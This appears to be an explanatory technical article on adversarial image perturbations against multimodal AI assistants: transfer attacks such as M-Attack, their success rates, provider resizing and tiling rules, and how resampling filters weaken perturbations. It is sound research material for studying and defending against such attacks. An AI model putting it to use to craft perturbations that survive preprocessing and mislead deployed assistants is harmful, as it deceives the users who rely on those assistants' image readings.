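# How adversarial image perturbations survive preprocessing in deployed AI assistants

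## What has to survive when a perturbed image is sent to an assistant?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed by an attacker to make a machine-learning model misread the image. To a person, the two versions look the same, except perhaps for a little noise. Researchers first studied the effect in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. It also occurs in AI assistants that accept pictures alongside text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker usually wants the assistant to describe a photograph of one thing as a photograph of another thing that the attacker has chosen.

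Before an uploaded image reaches the model, the service runs it through a preprocessing pipeline, the full set of steps applied to the image, such as resizing, cropping or compression. The assistant's vision encoder then turns the resulting pixels into vectors (lists of numbers) for the language model. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the encoder cuts the image into non-overlapping squares called patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into one vector. With 14-pixel patches, an image 224 pixels square becomes 256 vectors.

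### How small the change is

A perturbed image is x + δ, where x is the clean image and δ is the perturbation. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much any colour value of any pixel can change, so |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i. Colour values run from 0 to 255. With ε = 16, a value of 128 can move anywhere between 112 and 144, about 6% of the range in either direction. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3%. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept their main experiments to ε ≤ 16 because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

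A more recent test with human viewers roughly supports this. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed participants 50 images, half of them perturbed, and asked which were which. Participants spotted 42% of the perturbed images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. Perturbations at these budgets are therefore small but not invisible, although the participants knew to look for tampering and an ordinary user would not.

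The budget sets only a maximum, and attacks use different amounts of it. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed people 40 images, each perturbed at ε = 16 by one of four attacks, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the AnyAttack images and 30% of the M-Attack images, probably partly because AnyAttack's changes were typically larger. The root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change) was about 14.5 for AnyAttack and about 9 for M-Attack, on the 0 to 255 scale.

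Why should so little change a model's answer? Let gᵢ be the amount by which the model's score for the attacker's answer rises when colour value i goes up by one. For small changes, the perturbation moves the score by approximately

Σ gᵢδᵢ.

If the attacker sets each δᵢ to +ε or −ε, matching the sign of gᵢ, every term is positive and the sum becomes ε Σ|gᵢ|. A 224 × 224-pixel image has about 150,000 colour values, so about 150,000 small terms add together. Random noise of the same size has random signs, so its terms mostly cancel. The attack therefore depends on a close match between the perturbation and the model's sensitivities, and resizing or compression might spoil that match.

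### Surrogates, targets and success

The numbers gᵢ form the model's gradient, and computing it requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not give outsiders for closed assistants. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, an open model that anyone can download, and sends the perturbed image to the target model, the one the attacker wants to fool. The attack works when the two models are sensitive to similar patterns.

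M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, is a typical case. Its surrogates are three versions of CLIP, an open encoder trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The attacker chooses a goal image, whose content the assistant should report. Without using the assistant, the attacker then adjusts δ within the budget until the surrogates' vectors for x + δ point in nearly the same direction as their vectors for the goal image.

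The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of perturbed images for which the target model gives the answer the attacker wanted. Li and colleagues had the target describe both the perturbed image and the goal image, and counted a success when a judge model rated the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.3. By this measure, the ASR on OpenAI's GPT-4o was 95%. It was 13% when they required the description of the perturbed image to match every keyword that people had attached to the goal image.

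When answers are free text, another model usually judges whether an attack succeeded, and each study chooses its own judge, instructions and threshold. Success rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains that a judge's error rates can differ between target systems, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that such differences can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

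Sampling noise adds to the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested the same attack at ε = 16 on GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model, and report 60% in one comparison, 68% in another, and 53% on a larger set of 1,000 image pairs. Differences of a few points between such experiments therefore deserve little weight.

### Two ways to lose the effect

Let T stand for the whole preprocessing pipeline, f for the surrogate and F for the target. The attacker optimises x + δ on f. The target's encoder receives T(x + δ). For an attack that merely seeks a changed answer, *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) puts the attacker's problem this way: find an image z within ε of x such that

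F(T(z)) ≠ F(T(x)).

An attack that seeks a particular answer succeeds when F(T(x + δ)) equals that answer. Hu and colleagues write the same composition with π in place of T.

What remains of the perturbation after preprocessing is the residue

r = T(x + δ) − T(x).

If T only takes weighted averages of pixels, as resizing does before rounding, r is T applied to δ. Compression and rounding are not linear, so for them r also depends on the original image.

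The earlier sum also applies to the target. If hⱼ is the target's sensitivity to colour value j of the processed image, the perturbation changes the target's score by approximately Σ hⱼrⱼ. The attack can fail through pipeline loss, where the pipeline has shrunk or scrambled r, or through model mismatch, where the target's sensitivities h differ from the surrogate's sensitivities g that the attacker relied on. Model mismatch would remain even if the service left every pixel unchanged. A clean experiment varies one of these causes and holds the other fixed.

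| Image | Model that reads it | What can weaken the attack |
|---|---|---|
| x + δ | surrogate | nothing (the attacker's own test) |
| T(x + δ) | surrogate | pipeline loss |
| x + δ | target | model mismatch |
| T(x + δ) | target | both |

Kurakin and colleagues measured the loss caused by the pipeline alone. They computed perturbations on Inception v3, an image classifier, printed the images on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone, cropped the photographs and gave them back to the same classifier. Because the model didn't change, any loss came from the pipeline. Printing and photographing an image alters it more than a typical upload does, but the same reasoning applies. The researchers selected images that had fooled the classifier with high confidence before printing, and counted how many it classified correctly afterwards. With a perturbation budget of ε = 16, this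 "destruction rate" was 5.1% for perturbations made in a single step and 87.5% for perturbations made in many small steps towards the least likely class. Since the pipeline and budget were the same, the difference came from the perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative method finds subtler patterns, in which pixels depend on one another's exact values, and that the camera disrupts these patterns.

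Zhao and colleagues tested mismatch between encoders by computing perturbations on one open encoder and measuring their effect directly on others, without going through a commercial service. A perturbation from a CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches scored 0.55 for transfer to a CLIP encoder with 16-pixel patches, but only 0.09 for transfer to the large version of DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions.

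Their tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 also support this, though less clearly. Two CLIP surrogates with 32-pixel patches gave an ASR of 70%, and two with 14-pixel patches gave 6%. The service and the target were the same, but mismatch may not explain the whole gap, because changing the surrogate changes δ and therefore r. Surrogates with larger patches also tend to produce coarser perturbations, as Li and colleagues observed, and these may survive the pipeline better.

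Most other experiments are even less help in telling the two apart. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) measured destruction rates under blur, noise, rotation and compression, but it used different source and target networks, so the losses from image processing and from transfer between networks were combined. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that many earlier tests skipped the target's usual resizing and cropping, which can make the target look more vulnerable than it is.

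Tests on commercial assistants can only measure the combined loss from preprocessing and from transfer to a different model. Hu and colleagues ran a standard transfer attack at ε = 8 that succeeded on 78.5% of images against GPT-4o and 13.5% against Claude 3.7. The two services prepare images differently and run different models, so we can't tell from the percentages alone which difference mattered.

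### Two measures of survival

Signal survival describes the pixels. It is the root-mean-square size of the perturbation after preprocessing, divided by its size before:

signal survival = RMS(r) / RMS(δ).

Attack survival is the attack success rate with a preprocessing step divided by the rate without it. *MissClick* (2026) reports that JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 75% to below 21% in one test on OS-Atlas, a model that locates items on a computer screen. Attack survival was therefore below 0.28. The test was non-adaptive, meaning that the attacker had not accounted for the compression when optimising the perturbation. An adaptive attacker, who includes T or a range of guesses at T in the optimisation, may do better, so low attack survival in a non-adaptive test does not show that a preprocessing step is a reliable defence.

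Measured survival also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Inception v3 misread 63.7% of one randomly chosen set of single-step images at ε = 16 before printing and 63.6% afterwards, so attack survival by that count was essentially 1. But the destruction rate was 12.5%, meaning that one in eight of the perturbed images that had worked no longer did. Presumably the model newly misread a similar number of other images because the photographs were poor, since its accuracy on clean images also fell, from 85.3% to 79.8%. Counting only the attacker's chosen answer as success largely avoids this problem, because a bad photograph seldom produces that answer by accident.

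Attack survival can be 0 or 1 for the same signal survival. Suppose a perturbation combines broad blotches with a root-mean-square size of 4 and a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard with a size of 6.9. The patterns are unrelated, so their squares add (16 + 48 = 64), giving a total size of 8. If the pipeline averages neighbouring pixels, removing the checkerboard but leaving the blotches unchanged, the remaining size is 4 and signal survival is 0.5. Now suppose 100 such images are sent to two models, and every image fooled both models before the averaging. All 100 still work on the first model if it responds only to the blotches, so attack survival is 1, while none works on the second if it responds only to the checkerboard, so attack survival is 0. The remaining perturbation r has the same size in both cases, but its alignment with h differs.

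Real targets show a milder version of this. When Li and colleagues halved the budget of M-Attack from 16 to 8, the root-mean-square perturbation fell to about 0.56 of its former size. ASR fell from 95% to 82% on GPT-4o, from 78% to 46% on Google's Gemini 2.0 and from 29% to 5% on Claude 3.5. The attack therefore kept 86%, 59% and 17% of its original ASR on the three models after a nearly identical loss of signal. This comparison favors the attacker because the researchers recomputed the perturbation for the smaller budget, which an attacker can't do when a pipeline halves a finished perturbation.

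Attack survival is also harder to measure for a closed assistant, because it requires a success rate without the pipeline, and nobody outside the company can send an image around it. Researchers can add their own step before the upload and measure the extra loss it causes beyond what the service already does. Or they can rebuild a likely pipeline around an open model, where they control T and can measure r directly, though the open model's sensitivities may differ from the assistant's.

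## What do commercial assistants do to an uploaded image?

Outsiders can reconstruct part of the pipeline T from public documentation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules for image sizes and formats because developers who build on their models pay according to image size, and many need to locate objects in a picture. These rules are in the guides to the companies' APIs, the interfaces that other software uses to send requests to a model. The companies disclose much less about how they compute the colour values of a resized image.

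An uploaded image usually goes through these stages, in roughly this order. The app or website may alter the file before sending it. The server checks the file against upload limits, decodes it into a grid of pixels and converts the colours to red, green and blue values. It then resizes the image, pads or crops it to a convenient shape and, in some designs, cuts it into tiles, which are pieces hundreds of pixels wide that the encoder processes separately. Next, it normalises the values by shifting and scaling them to the range the encoder expects, and the encoder divides the result into patches.

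### Upload and decoding

In October 2026 OpenAI accepted PNG, JPEG, WebP and non-animated GIF files, with a limit of 512 MB in total per request. Anthropic's *Vision* guide, from the same autumn, lists the same four formats, with limits of 10 MB per image and 8,000 pixels per side. Claude receives only the first frame of an animated file. Google's *Image understanding* omits GIF but adds HEIC and HEIF, the formats iPhones use for photographs. Google Cloud's *Image understanding*, which covers Gemini for business customers, allows 7 MB for an image inside the request and 30 MB for one in Google's storage. Among smaller providers, xAI's *Image Understanding* (May 2026) limits Grok to JPEG and PNG files of up to 20 MiB, and Mistral's *Known limitations* gives a 20 MB limit and the same four formats as OpenAI.

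These limits hardly matter for a small test image, since 224 × 224 pixels take up only about 150 KB uncompressed. A 3000 × 2000 photograph takes up 18 MB uncompressed, and PNG compression, which preserves every pixel value, may not shrink it enough to meet Anthropic's 10 MB limit. That limit applies after base64 encoding, which writes the file as text and makes it about a third larger. The sender of a large perturbed photograph may therefore have to convert it to JPEG or resize it before uploading it.

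The guides cover decoding only briefly. Mistral is the most open, because it publishes its preprocessing library. According to Mistral's *Images*, the library decodes files with Pillow, a widely used Python package. In early November 2026, Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* listed format conversion and orientation correction among the service's steps but described neither. Orientation needs correcting because many cameras save pictures sideways with a tag indicating how to rotate them. Google advises developers to check the rotation themselves. None of the guides explains how colour conversion handles transparent pixels or photographs with unusual colour profiles.

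### Three ways to fit an image to an encoder

After decoding, the service must fit images of different sizes and shapes to one vision encoder. Open models commonly do this in one of three ways.

Models with a fixed input resolution convert every image to the same size. InternVL 3.5, an open model that Hu and colleagues examined, resizes its input to 448 × 448 pixels. The encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, accepts only 896 × 896. A fixed size makes the amount of computation predictable, but a wide photograph has to be squeezed, padded or cropped to fit a square.

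With dynamic resolution, the number of patches the encoder receives grows with the size of the image. Alibaba's Qwen-VL family works this way, with patches 14 pixels wide in Qwen2.5-VL and 16 in Qwen3-VL. A 448-pixel square image becomes 1,024 patches in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL. Pixtral, an open model from Mistral released in 2024, also takes images at their original size and shape and cuts them into 16-pixel patches.

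In practice, a dynamic design still needs a maximum image size, and the company running an open model may choose it. Scaleway, a French cloud company, shrinks any image sent to its copy of Pixtral if a side exceeds 1,024 pixels. Cerebras' *Image inputs* gives a maximum of 1,344 × 1,344 pixels for Kimi K3 on the company's dedicated servers and adds that configurations can vary. A researcher therefore can't determine exactly what a particular host does to an upload just by downloading the model's weights.

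In a tiled design, the service cuts the image into pieces, runs a fixed-size encoder on each one, and often adds a small overview of the whole picture. Gemma 3 can do something similar. In the Hugging Face thread *Image tokenization*, a member of Google's team explained that the model's fixed-size encoder handles non-square and high-resolution images poorly, so Google added "Pan and Scan", which selects crops of the picture when the model runs. Grok also used tiles, at least in 2025, when xAI's *Image understanding* guide described up to six tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, plus one extra. The May 2026 version of the guide omits this rule and gives no other resizing rule.

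### The documented resizing rules

OpenAI lets developers set a level of detail for each image: low, high, original or auto. Its newer models measure images in 32-pixel squares, counting a partly filled square at the edge as a whole one. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model, behaves as follows in the guide of October 2026:

- "Low" shrinks the image to fit within 512 × 512 pixels.
- "High" shrinks it to at most 2,500 squares, about 2.6 million pixels.
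- "Original" keeps the image's dimensions unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. If the result needs more than 30,000 squares, about 31 million pixels, the API rejects it.
- "Auto", the default, does the same as "original".

GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 both default to "original", but GPT-5.5 shrinks anything above 10,000 squares or 6,000 pixels on a side. GPT-5.4 defaults to "high", with a maximum side of 2,048 pixels. Despite the names, its "low" setting allows more squares (6,144) than "high" (2,500). GPT-5.2 has no "original" setting and allows 2,048 pixels on a side and 6,144 squares at every level. The setting can also determine whether the API accepts an image. According to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000 × 6000 picture needs 35,344 squares on GPT-5.6, so the API rejects it at "original" but shrinks and accepts it at "high".

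OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 use tiles. At the "high" or "auto" detail setting, the API first fits the image within 2048 × 2048 pixels. If the shorter side still exceeds 768 pixels, the API shrinks the image until that side is 768. It then counts the 512-pixel tiles needed to cover the result. According to a mid-2025 copy of OpenAI's guide, the model first receives a low-resolution version of the whole image and then the detailed crops.

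Anthropic publishes the most exact resizing rule, with code. Claude divides an image into squares of 28 × 28 pixels, which Anthropic calls visual tokens. The service finds the largest size with the same proportions that stays within a limit on the longer side and a limit on the number of tokens. These limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens for all other models. The token limit is usually the stricter one. For example, an A4 page scanned at 1075 × 1520 pixels is within 1,568 pixels on both sides but needs 2,145 tokens, so an older Claude model receives it at 924 × 1307.

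Anthropic's image size rule for older models has changed little. In October 2025, Anthropic listed limits of 1,568 pixels on the longest side and about 1,600 tokens.

Google measures images for its current models in tokens and doesn't give their sizes in pixels. Each token is a vector that represents part of the image, but Google doesn't say how many pixels a token covers. At the end of October 2026, Google's *Media resolution* listed a default of about 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, with other settings from 280 to 2,240. An earlier interface, described in Google Cloud's *Cloud AI Platform v1beta1 API*, has one setting with 64 tokens and two with 256. The higher of the two 256-token settings adds what Google calls "zoomed reframing".

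Google also still publishes a tile-based rule for counting image tokens, without naming the models it covers. An image with both sides at or below 384 pixels counts as 258 tokens. Google divides larger images into tiles of 768 × 768 pixels, which count as 258 tokens each. The rule probably applies to models before Gemini 3, because Streamingmeme's *Google expands Gemini image understanding with variable tokenization and 4K support*, a secondhand summary of Google Cloud's documentation, reports that Gemini 3 replaced "Pan and Scan" with a variable number of tokens. Mistral says only that its commercial service resizes images internally, and gives no sizes.

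### A large photograph and a small test image

GPT-6 Astra's default setting leaves an uploaded 3000 × 2000 photograph unchanged, because 5,922 squares (94 × 63) cover it, far fewer than the limit of 30,000.

At "high", the image can cover at most 2,500 squares. Scaling it to the area of 2,500 squares gives about 1960 × 1306 pixels, but partly filled squares at the edges bring the count to 62 × 41 = 2,542. Shrinking it slightly more gives about 1920 × 1280 pixels, which takes 60 × 40 = 2,400 squares.

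At the "high" detail setting, GPT-4o shrinks the photograph to 2048 × 1365 pixels to meet the first limit, then to 1152 × 768 to meet the second, and covers the result with six tiles.

For a recent Claude model, the limit on the longer side alone would allow 2576 × 1717 pixels. That size needs 5,704 tokens, which is too many, so the service shrinks the image to 2352 × 1568, which needs 4,704. For an older Claude model, it shrinks the image to 1344 × 896.

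To estimate the number of tiles, Google divides the shorter side by 1.5 to get a crop size, here 1,333 pixels, and then divides both sides by that number. Rounding up, as Google does in its own example, gives 3 × 2 = 6 tiles. If each tile covers 1,333 pixels of the photograph's width and is resized to 768 pixels wide, the picture shrinks to about 58% of its original width. This is only an estimate, because Google calls the formula rough.

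The second image is 224 × 224 pixels, the size to which Li and colleagues resized the source images for M-Attack.

| Model and setting | 3000 × 2000 photograph | Share of pixels left | 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3000 × 2000 | 100% | 224 × 224 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 1920 × 1280 | 41% | 224 × 224 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2048 × 1365 | 47% | 224 × 224 |
| GPT-4o, "high" | 1152 × 768 | 15% | 224 × 224 |
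| Claude 4.7 and later | 2352 × 1568 | 61% | 224 × 224 |
| Earlier Claude models | 1344 × 896 | 20% | 224 × 224 |
| Gemini, tile rule | 6 tiles of 768 × 768 | roughly a third | one piece, size not stated |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | not stated | not stated | not stated |

No assistant needs to shrink the small image, and OpenAI states that its API doesn't enlarge small images on these settings. The image's width is a multiple of both 28 and 32, so it exactly fills 8 × 8 of Claude's squares or 7 × 7 of GPT-6 Astra's. According to the documentation, a test image of this size therefore reaches Claude and GPT-6 Astra without any resizing.

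How GPT-4o resizes the image is less clear. A user in *Resize parameter for gpt-4-vision-preview*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an older version of the tile rule, in which the API scales the image so that its shortest side is 768 pixels. Read literally, that would enlarge the test image more than threefold, to 768 × 768. The current guide rules out this enlargement. According to the mid-2025 guide, the model receives a 512 × 512 version at the "low" setting, more than double the test image's width. Hu and colleagues' experiments, run mostly at that setting, also point to a fixed input of 512 × 512.

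Google's tile rule may also enlarge medium-sized images while shrinking large ones. In Google's example, an image of 960 × 540 pixels has a crop size of 360. If the service resizes each crop to a 768-pixel tile, it more than doubles the crop's width.

The defaults in the table have also changed a lot. GPT-4o keeps 15% of the photograph's pixels, while GPT-6 Astra keeps all of them. Older Claude models keep 20%, and newer ones keep 61%. Attacks on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 were therefore tested on services that shrink large photographs much more than current flagships do.

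### Padding, normalisation and patches

Once the image has its final size, the service fits it to a grid of squares. Claude's service pads the bottom and right edges of every image until both dimensions are multiples of 28 pixels, so the 924 × 1307 scanned page becomes 924 × 1316. On GPT-6 Astra's default setting, the squares covering the 3000 × 2000 photograph extend past the image by 8 pixels on one side and 16 on the other. OpenAI does not explain what fills the extra space.

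Normalisation then turns each colour value v into something like

(v/255 − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are constants fixed for each colour. It changes the scale of the numbers without discarding any of them. Mistral's library returns the picture in this form, and its guide shows values such as 0.952 in place of whole numbers up to 255.

The last step is dividing the image into patches, which can be smaller than the units used for billing. In Mistral's example, the patches are 14 pixels wide and the model merges each 2 × 2 block into one token, so each token covers 28 × 28 pixels, the same area as Claude's visual token. Hu and colleagues inferred patches of 14 pixels for Claude 3.7 and 16 for GPT-4.1-mini, half the width of the 28- and 32-pixel units that Anthropic and OpenAI use for billing. The simplest explanation is that both companies merge patches as Mistral does, though neither has confirmed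 it.

### What the providers leave undocumented

A researcher who wanted to rebuild one of these pipelines would know the output size in many cases, but would have to guess at several other things:

- The resampling filter, meaning the formula that decides how much each original pixel contributes to a new one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't name theirs. Anthropic's code calculates only the new dimensions, and its example of the resize itself leaves Pillow's filter at the default.
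- How many times the service resizes. GPT-4o's rule takes the large photograph from 3,000 pixels wide to 2,048 and then to 1,152, but the service could calculate the final size first and resize once.
- Where tiles begin and end. Google's six tiles of 1,333 pixels would cover more than the whole photograph, so they must overlap, extend past the edge or be smaller than the formula suggests.
- Whether the app or server compresses the image again, for instance by saving it as a JPEG.
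- The order of colour conversion, orientation correction and resizing, the colour of any padding, and the constants used in normalisation.

A photograph inside a PDF may reach the model at a different size from the same photograph sent on its own. Anthropic turns PDF pages into images at dimensions that the sender doesn't control. A 2025 copy of Google's *Document understanding* describes Gemini enlarging small PDF pages to 768 × 768 pixels and reducing large ones to at most 3072 × 3072.

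Apps and APIs can have different limits. Anthropic allows 20 images per message on claude.ai, its chat website, and 100 or 600 per API request, depending on the model. The size limit is 10 MB on both, but 5 MB for customers using Claude through Amazon Bedrock. API requests with more than 20 images have a stricter limit on dimensions, and Anthropic advises keeping each side to 3,000 pixels or less.

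It is unknown whether the apps process the pixels differently from the APIs. Anthropic gives its resizing rule by model and mentions no separate rule for claude.ai. OpenAI's and Google's developer guides describe API requests, but not what ChatGPT or the Gemini app does to a photograph before sending it or which level of detail the app requests. The level of detail could matter a great deal, because on GPT-6 Astra it determines whether the 3000 × 2000 photograph keeps its full resolution or shrinks to 512 × 341.

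Tests through an API offer more control. Anthropic lets developers ask for an error instead of automatic resizing, so a researcher can be sure Claude's service has not resized a test image. The service still converts the format, corrects the orientation and adds padding.

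## How do resizing, cropping and tiling weaken a perturbation?

When a service resizes an image, it computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the old pixels near the same spot. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, breaks this process, known as resampling, into four steps. The software finds the point in the old image that matches the centre of the new pixel, gathers the old pixels around that point, gives each one a weight according to its distance, and adds up the weighted values. Along one row of pixels,

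new(n) = Σ w(n, m) · old(m),

where the sum runs over the old pixels m, and the weights for each new pixel n add up to 1. The software then does the same along the columns.

The resizing weights depend on the image's dimensions before and after resizing, not on its content, so we can calculate how resizing changes the perturbation without seeing the photograph.

Shrinking an image always loses information. GPT-4o's documented resizing rule reduces a 3000 × 2000 photograph from 6 million pixels to about 885,000. A linear resize of that size must remove at least 85% of the independent ways in which the original pixels can vary.

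In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) found image changes that real resizing software cancels exactly. They screened 20 preprocessing configurations and, for 17 of them, could build pairs of images that had different correct answers to the same question but reached the model as identical numbers. The model's decision scores were also identical within each of the 18 pairs they scored. These changes were designed to vanish, whereas an adversarial perturbation usually vanishes only in part. How much of it vanishes depends largely on how finely it varies from pixel to pixel.

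### What averaging does to a wave

Any pattern along a row of pixels is a sum of waves, and because resizing is linear we can follow each wave separately. Take a perturbation

δ(n) = A cos(2πfn),

where A is the wave's height and f is its frequency in cycles per pixel, so that its period is 1/f pixels. If the software averages two neighbouring pixels, the result is

½[cos(2πfn) + cos(2πf(n + 1))] = cos(πf) · cos(2πf(n + ½)),

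times A. This is the same wave, read at the midpoint between the two pixels and multiplied by cos(πf).

The finest possible wave alternates between bright and dark from one pixel to the next. Its period is 2 pixels, so f = ½ and cos(πf) = 0, which means the bright and dark pixels cancel. A wave with a period of 4 pixels keeps 71% of its height, one with a period of 8 keeps 92%, and one with a period of 32 keeps 99.5%. In two dimensions the factors multiply, so averaging 2 × 2 blocks halves the height of a pattern with a period of 4 pixels in both directions.

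A perturbation that raises or lowers each pixel at random contains waves of all frequencies. Shrinking the image by averaging blocks of k × k pixels divides the perturbation's root-mean-square size by k, so signal survival is 0.5 when the image shrinks to half its width and 0.25 when it shrinks to a quarter. Most real perturbations are less random and should lose less.

The new pixel grid also can't represent a wave whose period is shorter than two of its own pixels. For the 3000 × 2000 photograph, that minimum period is 5.2 original pixels on GPT-4o, 4.5 on older Claude models and 2.6 on newer ones. It stays at 2 on GPT-6 Astra's default setting, which doesn't resize the photograph.

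Broad waves help an attacker only if the target responds to them. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that restricting perturbations to broad waves helped against defended image classifiers but was not effective for transfer between undefended ones.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) reports that the image changes that most effectively fool a classifier lie along the same directions that contribute most to its normal performance. Blurring images enough to remove everything an attacker might use would therefore also make the classifier less accurate on clean images.

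### Filters and aliasing

The resampling filter determines the weights. Nearest-neighbour copies the closest pixel. Bilinear weights fall linearly with distance, while bicubic weights follow a curve that dips slightly below zero, which keeps edges sharper. An area filter averages the old pixels that the new pixel covers, weighting them equally.

Filters with the same name can still behave very differently in different programs. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) explain in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that a filter should widen as the image shrinks, so that each new pixel draws on all the old pixels it replaces. Many common programs omit this widening, called anti-aliasing, and keep the filter at a fixed width. When such a program shrinks an image to a quarter of its width, a bilinear filter averages two of every four pixels in a row and skips the others.

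The percentages below show how much of a wave's height remains after each of these filters takes its weighted average. They come from the filters' standard formulas, for an image shrunk to a quarter of its width.

| Filter | Old pixels used per row | Period 2 | Period 4 | Period 8 | Period 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 2 | 0% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
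| Bicubic, fixed width | 4 | 0% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Area | 4 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 91% |
| Bilinear, anti-aliased | 8 | 0% | 0% | 39% | 81% |
| Bicubic, anti-aliased | 16 | 0% | 0% | 49% | 94% |

A bicubic filter preserves more than a bilinear one in both versions. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) uses this difference to explain why resizing while computing a perturbation did less harm with a bicubic filter than with a bilinear one.

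Whether the fixed-width filters cancel a wave depends on the exact reduction. When the width shrinks by a factor of four, each new pixel falls midway between two old ones, and a wave with a period of two pixels cancels out. When it shrinks by a factor of three, each new pixel falls exactly on an old one, so the filters copy that pixel, as nearest-neighbour does, and the wave keeps its full height.

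The 100% scores for nearest-neighbour can also overstate how well an attack survives. Nearest-neighbour takes every fourth pixel. If the perturbation alternates between +8 and −8 in fine stripes, all of those pixels have the same sign, and the stripes become a uniform brightness change of 8. This removes the pattern that fooled the surrogate, even though signal survival is still 1.

This is aliasing, in which a wave too fine for the new grid reappears as a coarser one. After this fourfold reduction, a wave with frequency f has 4f cycles per new pixel, and it appears with a frequency equal to the distance from 4f to the nearest whole number. For a wave with a period of 5 pixels, 4f is 0.8, so it appears with a frequency of 0.2, which is a period of 5 new pixels or 20 old ones. This false wave has 81% of the original height with a fixed-width bilinear filter, 25% with an area filter, and 5%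 with an anti-aliased bilinear filter. Anti-aliasing therefore mostly removes fine perturbations, while a fixed-width filter turns them into coarser patterns that the attacker probably didn't intend.

The kind of filter a service uses depends partly on its software. Parmar and colleagues shrank an image of a circle by a factor of eight with several libraries. Pillow widened its bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos filters (Lanczos is a longer filter that comes closer to an ideal cut-off), while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch produced strong aliasing on their default settings at the time. But *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes Pillow's default as sampling only a few pixels. The two accounts are compatible if the 2020 description refers to nearest-neighbour, which reads only one source pixel for each output pixel in any library.

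The number of resizing steps also affects how much of a perturbation survives. Halving an image twice with a fixed-width bilinear filter averages four pixels, which removes a wave with a period of 4 pixels, while reducing the image to a quarter in one step with the same filter leaves 71% of the wave. Shocher shows that ordinary resizing software typically produces such mismatches. When he reduced 50 image crops from 2,047 to 255 pixels in one to five steps, some of a classifier's top answers changed with the number of steps. The success of an attack on GPT-4o could therefore depend on whether its service shrinks large photographs once or twice.

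Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, compared three filters in front of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Their system shrank images from 1,024 to 224 pixels square. The attacks were not transfer attacks: they found perturbations by sending many queries to the system and observing its answers. The researchers measured how large the perturbation had to be, using the square root of the summed squared changes, so a larger number means a weaker attack. These are the results for one of the attacks, HopSkipJump, when any wrong answer counted as success:

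| Filter | Attack ignores resizing | Attack accounts for resizing |
|---|---|---|
| No resizing | 3.6 | not applicable |
| Nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |

The order matches the wave calculation. With nearest-neighbour resizing, only one original pixel in 21 reaches the classifier, so a perturbation spread over all the pixels must be √21, or about 4.6, times as large, which explains the figure of 16.5 (3.6 × 4.6). The adaptive attack avoids nearly all of this increase. It still needs a somewhat larger perturbation with bilinear resizing, but an area filter would have required one 4.6 times the original size, even with full knowledge of the resizing. The bilinear filter in this test was therefore probably a fixed-width one.

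### Why enlarging does less harm

Enlarging an image also changes its pixels, but it can weaken a perturbation without erasing it. When a bilinear filter doubles an image's width, it replaces each old pixel with two new ones, each combining three quarters of that pixel with one quarter of a neighbour. A perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 along a row becomes +4, +4, −4, −4 and so on. The stripes are half as strong and twice as wide, whereas halving the image's width would have erased them.

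If the new pixel values haven't been rounded, a program that knows the filter can also calculate the old ones from them. Shocher proves more generally that, with properly matched filters, enlarging and then shrinking an image returns the original. Shrinking the image first discards fine detail that enlarging can't restore.

Enlarging an image alone can spoil an attack, because the encoder doesn't reverse the change of scale. If a service enlarges a 224-pixel test image to 512 pixels, as GPT-4o's may do on its "low" setting, each 16-pixel patch covers only 7 × 7 of the original pixels. In a surrogate that takes the image at 224 pixels, a patch of the same size covers 16 × 16.

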